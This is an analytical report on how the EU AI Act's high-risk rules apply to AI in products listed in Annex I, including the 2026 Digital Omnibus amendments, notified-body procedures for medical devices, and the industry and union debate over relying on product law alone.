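# The EU AI Act and the product-safety laws in its Annex I

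## Which products containing AI count as high-risk

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the Act's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws covering medical devices, toys, lifts and other products. AI that is part of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if it meets a two-part test in Article 6(1).

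*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, revised the product route. It rewrote the definition of a safety component, moved machinery from one half of Annex I to the other and delayed the route's starting date. How much the AI Act should add to laws that already govern the products this route covers remains in dispute.

### The New Legislative Framework

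Many EU product laws follow a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), whose present form dates from 2008. A law on this model sets essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a product that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is normally voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't use it has to prove compliance some other way.

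Before a product can be sold, it must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the law. EU legislators choose from eight main procedures, called modules A to H, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe how they differ. Under module A, which is meant for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. Most of the others involve a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation approved by a member state. In module B, for example, the notified body examines the design, and a further module covers production. Some laws allow the manufacturer to use module A only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Whichever module applies, the manufacturer then declares conformity and affixes the CE mark, after which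 it can sell the product throughout the EU.

The AI Act has the same architecture, as Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, stress. Its essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15:

- Article 9: risk management
- Article 10: quality and governance of training, validation and testing data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic logging of events
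- Article 13: transparency and instructions for the organisations that use the system
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

### The two halves of Annex I

Whether Articles 9 to 15 bind a manufacturer directly depends on which section of Annex I lists its product law. Section A now lists eleven laws, which cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostic devices (tests on samples such as blood). For high-risk AI in these products, Articles 9 to 15 apply alongside the product law.

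Section B covers cars and other motor vehicles, two- and three-wheelers, farm and forestry vehicles, civil aviation, rail and marine equipment. Since July 2026 it has also covered machinery, which legislators moved there to deal with overlaps between the machinery rules and the AI Act. Under the amended Article 2(2), very little of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) still classifies these systems as high-risk, and Article 60a lets member states allow testing in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 112 also apply. Most of them amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The rest deal with matters such as transition and review. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the sector law has incorporated the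 high-risk requirements.

An AI system in an aircraft can be high-risk under the Act even though Articles 9 to 15 impose no duties on its maker. Those duties will apply only once the aviation rules include them.

### The Article 6(1) test

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk when two conditions are met. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law, or be such a product itself, and that law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. This applies whether the AI comes inside the product or separately, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

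The Commission's guidelines on applying the test exist only in draft. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft interprets the Act as it stood before the July amendments. It is also not binding, and its general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

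Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Since July, fulfilling a safety function has meant that the component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, usually the product's manufacturer, largely determines the intended purpose through the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, but has much less control over what happens when the system fails. The European Commission treats this definition as independent of those in the product laws, so a part may be a safety component under the AI Act but not under, say, machinery law.

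The July amendments added two paragraphs on what counts as a safety component. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) includes AI whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety, "notwithstanding" paragraph 1a.

Since 1b prevails, the exclusion in 1a covers only AI that is not meant for safety and is harmless when it fails. Such AI already fell outside the definition, so for most products 1a clarifies the law without changing it. The Commission's draft gives the example of a gas boiler. AI that tunes combustion for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome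 is a cold room or a higher bill.

Property may be the exception, because the definition in Article 3(14) includes components whose failure endangers property, whereas 1b mentions only health and safety. An optimisation system that could wreck equipment but not hurt anyone seems to satisfy the definition but be excluded by 1a, and 1b would not bring it back in. However, damage to property could itself count as a safety-related aspect, in which case 1a would not apply. The text does not settle this, and the May draft could not because it was written earlier.

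Many product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The European Commission holds that AI in such a product can still be high-risk, although on a literal reading it never would be, because the product is not "required" to undergo third-party assessment. The Commission argues that the manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot decide the risk class, and that self-assessment available only with harmonised standards counts as scrutiny equivalent to third-party assessment. Its best support is recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, where legislators took the same position for toys.

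The Digital Omnibus also supports the Commission's reading. The amended Article 43(3) confirms that manufacturers with a high-risk AI component keep any self-assessment option their product law gives them, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements. This provision would apply to nothing if products with a self-assessment option were never high-risk. The Commission's reading therefore seems right, although it oddly allows a product to count as high-risk because its law provides for outside assessment, and then reach the market without that assessment.

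The new Article 6(1c) narrows the product condition. An outside assessment no longer counts if the law requires it only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum.

### How a change in product law changes the AI's status

The AI Act relies on the product law to set a product's risk level. If that law stops requiring a notified body for some class of device, the AI in those devices stops being high-risk under Article 6(1) without any amendment to the AI Act.

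The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the class determines whether a notified body has to be involved. Guidance from the MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, ties high-risk status to that involvement. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* summarises the high-risk group as classes IIa, IIb and III, plus classes B, C and D for in vitro diagnostics. Basic class I devices and devices that hospitals make for their own use are not high-risk. However, the law firm Gleiss Lutz points out that virtually no software is in class I under the MDR's current Rule 11, which classifies software.

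In December 2025 the Commission proposed to change Rule 11, though the old version still applies. Under the proposal, an app that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk, even if its code stayed the same. The law firm Covington expects that the change could reduce the number of medical AI systems in the high-risk category. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* instead reads the new wording as largely confirming that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or higher, and Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* finds the effect unclear. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación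 de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

### Four products

A program that marks suspicious spots on a lung CT scan is itself a medical device, so it doesn't matter whether it is a safety component. Article 6(1a) only takes systems out of the category of safety components, so the program's maker can't use it to avoid the high-risk label by arguing that the program merely saves the radiologist time. Under the current Rule 11, the software is in class IIa or above, and a notified body must assess it. It is therefore high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 apply directly. AI that runs an insulin pump, an example from the law firm King & Spalding, is also high-risk, but as a safety component.

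Whether the AI in a talking toy is high-risk depends on what the AI does. The Commission's draft excludes AI that recommends music in a connected toy. A doll that holds open conversations with a small child is harder to exclude. Its purpose is play, but the draft counts incorrect outputs as failures and serious psychological trauma as harm to health, and a doll could also talk a child into something physically dangerous. The draft also requires the danger to be more than theoretical, so much depends on the toy's design and the age of its users. A filter intended to block harmful answers would be a safety component because of that purpose alone. If the AI is a safety component and the Toy Safety Regulation calls for outside assessment of the toy, the AI is high-risk, even where the manufacturer can opt out of that assessment by using standards.

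If a third party tests a radio product only for spectrum use, the AI in it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because of the exclusion in Article 6(1c). This holds even if the AI has a safety function, as in a smart thermostat that guards against overheating, because the product does not meet its own condition in Article 6(1). The exclusion probably covers most radio products that would otherwise count as high-risk. The European Commission notes that manufacturers can assess their own compliance with the safety requirements in the Radio Equipment Directive, without a notified body and without having to use harmonised standards. Third-party checks on radio products will therefore usually concern something other than safety.

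A forklift's AI system that detects a person in its path and brakes clearly has a safety function. The draft gives the similar example of a vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. Whether the braking system needs outside assessment depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (a different list from the AI Act's Annex I), which includes machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". If the system falls under that entry, it is high-risk. A maker might argue that it does not, if the model no longer changes after delivery. Either way, machinery is now in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 9 to 15 of the Act do not bind the maker directly, and the equivalent duties must come through the Machinery Regulation.

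### When the rules start, and products already on sale

The rules for AI that is high-risk through Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Those for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

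Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rule applies to the type and model rather than the individual unit, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones without new certification. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

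This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid changing the design, which is harder for software than for a lift. It is unclear how much they can update a product before it loses the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines that as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or as a change of intended purpose. A product first sold in 2027 will not have been assessed against those requirements, so its maker has no obvious baseline for judging whether an update is a substantial modification.

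## How a notified body checks the AI in a product

The program that marks suspicious spots on lung CT scans already needs a notified body under the MDR. From August 2028 the AI Act will also require a check of the AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 43(3), which sets the procedure. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act become part of the MDR procedure, so the maker doesn't go through a second assessment. The notified body also assesses the maker's quality management system (its documented procedures for controlling design, testing, changes and monitoring) against Article 17 of the AI Act.

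Some software is high-risk on two grounds. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device and also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Under the amended Article 43(3), such a program goes through only the product procedure.

### What the notified body can demand

Annex VII of the AI Act contains a complete notified-body procedure, which legislators wrote mainly for biometric systems. Article 43(3) applies selected parts of it to products. Point 3 covers the approval of the quality management system, including any later changes to it. Point 5 covers surveillance: the notified body carries out periodic audits, may visit the premises where the maker designs and tests its systems, and may run further tests. The other selected parts concern the AI itself:

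- **Data (point 4.3).** The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for its task. Access can be remote.
- **Tests (point 4.4).** It may demand more evidence or further tests from the maker. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model (point 4.5).** It may get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.
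- **Retraining (point 4.6, fifth paragraph).** If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the maker must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body has to explain what was wrong with the data.

Suppose the lung program performs well overall, but few of its training scans came from older machines. The notified body can inspect the data, ask for separate results on scans from those machines, and test the program on such scans itself if the results are unconvincing. It would rarely need to examine the model's internals. If the data don't represent the hospitals where the program is meant to be used, the maker will have to retrain it rather than just submit new paperwork.

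The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have removed these powers for products by dropping points 4.3 to 4.6. BSI (2026), a certification company that runs a notified body for medical devices, objected that bias and gaps in the data could then go undetected. BSI earns money from such checks, but its objection is sound because it is hard to verify the quality of data without seeing them. The European Parliament and Council kept all four points in the final law.

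The explicit assessment of the quality management system is new in Article 43(3). It changes little for most medical devices, because the MDR already provides for an audit of the maker's system. It may matter more for a toy that goes through module B, which does not cover the maker's procedures. As the text reads, the toy maker now needs its quality system assessed too.

Some products can go on sale before a notified body has examined the data behind them. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the MDR lets the body examine the technical files of a representative sample. According to the MDCG, the same sampling rules apply to AI. A maker with several class IIa programs in one category could therefore get its certificate after the notified body has examined only one program's file, which might not be the lung program's.

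Products also don't seem to get a separate AI certificate. Article 43(3) leaves out the paragraphs of point 4.6 under which a notified body would issue one, so the result presumably goes into the medical-device certificate. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, likewise describes a single integrated procedure.

### One file for two laws

Under Article 11(2), the maker must draw up a single set of technical documentation containing everything that both laws require. Other provisions, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, let the maker choose how far to merge the work behind that documentation. Article 8(2) lets it build the AI testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures it already has under the product law. Article 9(10) does the same for risk management and Article 17(3) for quality management.

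The fullest advice on using these options is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from June 2025. The MDCG issued it jointly with the AI Board, the committee of member-state representatives set up under the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6 strongly encourages makers to merge, but says the device must still comply fully with both laws. It isn't binding, and parts of it, such as its unit-by-unit answer on devices already on sale, are out of date because it predates the Digital Omnibus.

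The guidance is most useful for showing what a medical file already contains and what the AI Act adds:

| Part of the file | Under the MDR | Added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights, including those from biased data |
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the intended patients | Origin, preparation, gaps and possible biases of the training, validation and testing data |
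| Traceability | Device identifiers and registration | Automatic logs of how the system operates |
| Information and oversight | Purpose, operation and limits of the device | Information that helps the hospital interpret the output, and measures for human oversight |
| Monitoring after sale | Performance, safety problems and corrective action | Interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |

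The lung program's existing risk file will already cover missed tumours. The maker would now also have to consider whether the program misses them more often in some groups of patients, and whether that amounts to discrimination. The clinical study may supply some of the evidence, but it won't show who labelled the training scans or how the maker looked for bias.

Merging is also harder where the two laws use similar words for different things. A "user" under the MDR is the health professional or layperson who uses the device, while a "deployer" under the AI Act is the person or organisation under whose authority the system operates. For the lung program, the user would often be the radiologist and the deployer the hospital. The MDCG warns against treating the terms as equivalent, so instructions written for the user may not suit the deployer, or vice versa.

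Human oversight can conflict with patient safety. Article 14 of the AI Act requires, where appropriate, a way to interrupt the system, such as a stop button. The MDCG points out that a surgeon who interrupts a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment could put the patient at risk. It leaves the maker to decide the right level of oversight in the risk assessment. This seems sensible, because Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk and any halt to be "in a safe state".

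So merging can spare a maker from writing the same thing twice, but it does not remove any requirement. How much work it saves will depend partly on what notified bodies accept. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply. It must also ask the European standards bodies for standards or other documents that help makers comply with both laws together. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the AI part of the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

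### The route without a notified body

The maker of the lung program must use a notified body. Where a product law does allow self-assessment based on harmonised standards, Article 43(3) preserves that option only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt, for example if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time.

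Suppose a talking doll's AI is a safety component. If its maker can apply standards on risk management, data and logging, but none exists for human oversight, the maker cannot use self-assessment. At present, none of these requirements has a published standard. The only published standard covers quality management under Article 17, which is not among the requirements that standards must cover for self-assessment.

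The same paragraph of Article 43(3) also states that high-risk status does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, and that manufacturers need not choose a third-party assessment "only because" the product contains high-risk AI. The better reading is that the presence of AI does not in itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body, but a lack of AI standards can. Recital 20 of the Digital Omnibus supports this reading, since it describes manufacturers relying on harmonised standards to comply with both laws. A doll maker that follows every toy standard but has no AI standards to follow might still rely on Article 43(3) to assess itself, but that would leave the condition about AI standards with no effect.

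Article 43(3) does not specify who assesses the quality management system on this route, and the relevant points of Annex VII are written as if there is a notified body. Presumably the manufacturer checks its own system, as providers of most Annex III systems do.

### How a notified body gains power over AI

Member states approve notified bodies for particular laws, such as the one on medical devices. Under Article 43(3), a body approved under a Section A law may also assess high-risk AI, but only if the authorities checked it against four paragraphs of Article 31 as part of that approval. The body must be independent of the provider and its competitors (paragraph 4). It must not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement (paragraph 5). It must have professional integrity and competence in the field (paragraph 10). It must also have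 permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements (paragraph 11).

BSI sees little difficulty with independence, impartiality and integrity, because the product laws have similar rules. The problem is competence in AI, because the authorities that approved medical notified bodies checked whether their staff could assess medical devices, and often did so before the AI Act existed. On a strict reading of Article 43(3), many of the bodies it was meant to help would therefore fail its test. Under the same article, however, the assessment behind the existing approval is the evidence of compliance, which could mean that the approval is sufficient. That reading would make the provision workable, but it would let bodies assess AI before any authority has checked whether they know how.

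It is also uncertain how long this power lasts. Recital 18 of the Digital Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) contains no such limit. The article requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, just as the 18 months run out, but doesn't state that their power ends then.

Suppose the lung program's notified body applies in time and is still waiting when the rules start on 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, the body's power to assess the program's AI ended six months earlier. If only the article counts, the body can probably continue while the authority considers its application. The article's version has the stronger legal basis, because a recital can help to interpret an EU law but can't override its provisions. The recital's version would also be odd, as the power would expire before any product maker had to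 comply with the high-risk rules.

However, the introduction to Annex XIV is binding, and it reserves conformity assessments for bodies designated under the AI Act. That fits a short exception better than an open-ended one. Article 43(3) also doesn't address what happens if an application takes years. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, a certificate issued by a body whose application is still pending in August 2028 would be open to challenge.

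The scenario is quite likely. Team-NB expected that designation might not begin until early 2027, because EU and national implementing measures have to come first. Notified bodies would then have about a year and a half to obtain their designations and assess their clients' AI before the rules apply.

A new Article 28(8) is meant to speed this up. A body seeking approval under both the AI Act and a Section A law can submit one application and go through one assessment. Bodies that already have approval under a product law can use the same route for their AI designation, and a body approved under several Section A laws has to apply only once. The body deals with the notifying authority that handles the product law, unless the member state has chosen another. The single application is available only if the product law provides for one. BSI argued before the law's adoption that the MDR does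 not, because its application form covers only activities under the MDR. Unless legislators change that, medical notified bodies may have to make a separate application, though they can reuse documents from their existing approval. BSI wanted authorities to treat such an application as an extension of scope and to check only the skills that AI requires.

Annex XIV defines those skills more closely through a list of codes for the products and technologies a notified body may assess. To assess the lung program, a body would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. If the maker added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the body would probably also need AIH 0301, for generative AI. A body that is competent to assess image recognition could therefore be unable to assess the next version of the same product.

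### After the product is on sale

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the modified system goes to new customers or stays with the hospital that already uses it. The MDR has its own rules on changes to certified devices, and the MDCG treats substantial modification as a separate concept. Further guidance on how the two fit together will come in the Commission's guidelines. Until then, the maker has to check each update of the lung program against both laws.

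The maker can reduce the uncertainty by planning changes in advance. When a system continues to learn after sale, its changes don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them beforehand and the notified body considered them in the initial assessment. The MDCG would not treat such changes as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. It expects the documentation to specify the changes clearly, describe the initial level of performance and explain how the maker will validate what happens later.

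The makers of many medical programs retrain them and release new versions, rather than having them learn while in use. The exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, so it may not cover these updates. But the general definition of a substantial modification, which applies to every kind of AI system, also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, as long as the intended purpose stays the same. A maker that had its retraining plan assessed at the start therefore has a good argument that it does not need a new assessment each time it retrains the program.

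Under Article 74(3), the authority that already monitors a product normally supervises its AI too, so the market surveillance authority for medical devices also supervises the AI in them. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination between the two. Where the product law already has equivalent procedures for dealing with dangerous or non-compliant products, the authority uses those instead of the AI Act's. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over some systems built on general-purpose models, but not over those related to Annex I products. A national authority would therefore supervise the lung program even if the company behind it had also developed the general-purpose model inside it.

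Both laws require the maker to monitor performance after sale, and it can combine the two monitoring plans if this gives an equivalent level of protection. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The MDCG expects the main addition for medical devices to be monitoring how the AI interacts with other systems. The AI Act also requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider.

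Makers of medical devices and in vitro diagnostics report incidents through different systems depending on the type of harm. Under Article 73(10), they report an incident under the AI Act only if it involves a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. They report deaths and serious harm to health through the system for medical devices. If the lung program missed a tumour and the patient was seriously harmed, its maker would use the medical system. If the program missed tumours more often in one ethnic group, in breach of discrimination law, the maker would also have to report under the AI Act. Serious damage to property alone seems to fall outside both systems.

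This division applies only to medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Makers of toys, lifts and other Section A products must report every kind of serious incident the AI Act defines, including death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property, in addition to any report their product law requires.

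## The two positions on overlapping AI and product rules

From August 2028 a notified body will have to check the lung program against the AI Act as well as the MDR. Many manufacturers want legislators to move the remaining Section A laws to Section B, so that AI requirements apply to products only through product law. Most EU governments want the AI Act to keep applying directly, and so do testing companies, trade unions and groups representing doctors and consumers. Both sides say they want the same level of protection, but they disagree about which law can provide it.

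### The case for product law alone

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argues on behalf of MedTech Europe, the device manufacturers' association, that the risk from medical AI is inseparable from the device. For example, the maker of software that helps pathologists find cancer must already show that the software works clinically, manage its safety throughout its life and monitor it after sale. A separate pathway for the AI would repeat that work without adding a "meaningful patient safety check". Notified bodies that specialise in medical devices can also judge an AI error by what it would do to a patient.

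DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) makes the case most fully. The trade association for digital industries published it in April, midway through the negotiations. The *Q&A* wrongly describes the present system as two separate conformity assessments, which Article 43(3) in fact combines. Its better argument is that one procedure can still contain two full sets of rules. Where the AI Act overlaps with the MDR, or with the Machinery Regulation's rules on risk assessment and reliability, the manufacturer has to satisfy both laws.

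The two laws can also conflict. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, whereas the MDR allows a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. The laws also differ on when an update needs a new assessment. A joint procedure can't resolve such conflicts, but legislators could by writing the AI requirements into the MDR.

DIGITALEUROPE also expects bottlenecks, citing Team-NB's estimate that only about 20 of 44 medical notified bodies intend to seek designation under the AI Act. It doubts that the general AI standards now being prepared will give the presumption of conformity that self-assessment depends on. If the AI requirements were in the product laws, committees that know each type of product could write the standards. DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the present system at €31 billion over five years.

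Supporters deny that this is deregulation. DIGITALEUROPE says nobody thinks AI is inconsistently regulated in cars or aircraft, which are already in Section B. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) would have made the AI Act's high-risk requirements count as essential requirements under each product law. They would also have barred the Commission from going beyond those requirements when it wrote the details, so that no sector would have stricter AI rules than the Act's.

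DIGITALEUROPE argues that the delay to August 2028 would leave enough time to adapt the product laws, but Olbrechts accepts that there could be a period when neither set of rules clearly applies. He wants the Commission to write AI requirements into the MDR quickly, with firm starting dates, and he wants investment in the AI skills of notified bodies.

### The case for applying both laws

Medical-device law requires products to be safe and to perform as intended. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, written by three academics in March 2026, argues that these requirements do not fully cover biased training data, opaque models or unequal results across groups of patients. TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A contained no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE cites this finding but objects that it describes the law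 as it stands, not as it would be after the change. The objection is fair, but the finding shows how much the Commission would have to write.

The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, also predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE considers that estimate far too long, because the Commission can adopt delegated acts much faster than legislators can pass new laws. Health Action International objects that nothing guarantees when the Commission will adopt those acts or what they will contain.

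Many of the risks arise only once a product is in use. The AI Act gives hospitals duties as deployers, including human oversight and monitoring, whereas the MDR deals mainly with manufacturers. Health Action International fears that without these duties doctors would have little guidance on when to trust an AI system and when to question it. Parliament's amendments carried over the requirements for the AI system itself but not the deployer's duties in Article 26, and this omission is the most serious problem with the claim that only the legal channel would change.

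Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue the workers' case on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The AI Act's rules on data and logging are meant for such cases.

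Ståhl and Romani object that removing machinery from Section A leaves these protections unsettled until August 2028. This overstates the loss, because the Act's high-risk rules would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. Their concern about what happens afterwards is stronger, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the protections over. Technical standards can't make up for any protection it omits, because they only explain how to meet requirements already in the law.

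The last argument is that if each product law had its own AI rules, a company that used the same vision system in a lift, a toy and a machine could face three versions of one requirement. Health Action International argues that separate rules would move the complexity elsewhere rather than remove it. The Commission's AI Office has argued that the Act already lets makers combine their procedures and that a single horizontal law is more consistent.

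On 7 April 2026, 32 organisations signed an open letter against emptying Section A, according to DIGITALEUROPE. They included groups representing consumers (BEUC), doctors (CPME) and hospitals (HOPE). The German MEP Tiemo Wölken also wants both laws to apply. The TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association, warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices in its September 2026 press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*.

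### The German Medical Association's fallback

The Commission's proposal for revising the MDR would move medical devices out of Section A. The German Medical Association (2026) responded in a July position paper that it would prefer them to stay, but it also set out what it would need if they moved.

Its main condition is that the move must not take effect until replacement rules are in force, both for devices that contain AI and for the use of AI. Otherwise, there could be a period when neither the AI Act nor replacement rules applied to these devices.

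Under its own proposal, the Commission would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when it wrote rules for medical devices. The Association also wants this changed to "include", because it fears that the proposed wording would allow the Commission to weaken the requirements. It wants the MDR itself to cover human oversight and the duties of deployers, because it considers them too important to leave to delegated acts alone. It argues that doctors must be able to oversee what an AI system recommends because they are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment.

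These conditions address most of the objections to the move without rejecting the idea of a single law. They are also similar to what Olbrechts asks for, except that he wants the Commission to act quickly, while the Association wants the move to wait until the Commission has acted.

### What the holders stand to gain or lose

Manufacturers pay for compliance, so the members of DIGITALEUROPE, MedTech Europe and the German device makers' association BVMed would gain directly from fewer duplicate requirements. BVMed wants the AI rules "legally integrated" into the MDR. DIGITALEUROPE says 48 industry associations signed a joint letter on the omnibus in March 2026.

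DIGITALEUROPE accuses certifiers, who sell the tests, of defending a system that guarantees them mandatory work. The TÜV-Verband does lobby to preserve independent testing and to prevent the abolition of recertification for medical devices, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026). But in medicine, its members probably have less at stake in where the AI rules belong than DIGITALEUROPE implies, because notified bodies would check most medical AI under either arrangement. More money is at stake in products that makers could assess themselves if the right standards existed.

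The other groups that hold this position have less commercial interests. Trade unions represent the people a faulty machine could injure, and they don't pay for compliance. Doctors want manufacturers and hospitals to share responsibility for the AI that doctors use. HOPE's position is harder to explain by self-interest, because its members are hospitals and would have to carry out the deployer duties it wants to keep.

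The EU institutions have interests too. Governments answer to both manufacturers and workers, and Parliament's majority cited competitiveness as one of its reasons for the change. The Commission would gain influence if the Section A laws moved, because it would write the delegated acts.

### From the Commission's proposals to the July 2026 law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The proposal left the two sections of Annex I unchanged and focused on delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for products would have started 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than 2 August 2028.

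On 16 December the Commission went further for medical devices. In a separate proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, it suggested moving both laws to Section B. Industry treated this as a precedent. In *AI omnibus* (February 2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the same treatment for all Annex I products and singled out machinery and radio equipment. It also wanted legislators to pass the delay as a separate law. Some high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and it feared that this deadline would push Parliament and the Council into a quick deal that left the overlap unresolved.

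The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament took up the industry's main demand in its vote on 26 March, deleting Section A, moving all its laws to Section B and giving the Commission powers to add AI requirements to twelve product laws. Parliament said that applying two laws in parallel could create legal uncertainty, higher costs and competitive disadvantages without any additional benefit for health, safety or fundamental rights. Negotiations began the same day as the vote.

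The governments refused to empty Section A. A leaked note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records "no support in the Council" for the change. The Council presidency, which negotiates for the governments, wrote that it would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and expected it to cause legal fragmentation.

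The note did not mean the governments opposed every change. A week earlier, DIGITALEUROPE had reported that economy ministries in six countries, including France, Italy and Poland, were open to the merger or to related simplifications. Germany had proposed that product rules take precedence where they overlapped with the AI Act. These reports are compatible with the note, because a ministry can be open to an idea that its government does not support, and Germany's proposal was for a different change.

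The presidency therefore drafted a counter-offer in five parts:

- The Commission could switch off AI Act requirements that a product law already covered equally well.
- It would publish guidelines on combining procedures under the two laws.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of high-risk systems.
- Makers would not have to examine risks that their AI system manifestly did not pose.
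- Makers would keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure.

It also asked the governments how much further they would go if Parliament rejected this. Option A was to offer nothing more. Option B added work on standards that would connect the two laws, and option C clarified which risks counted, particularly for machinery and radio equipment. Option D combined that clarification with moving some laws to Section B, naming only the Machinery Regulation.

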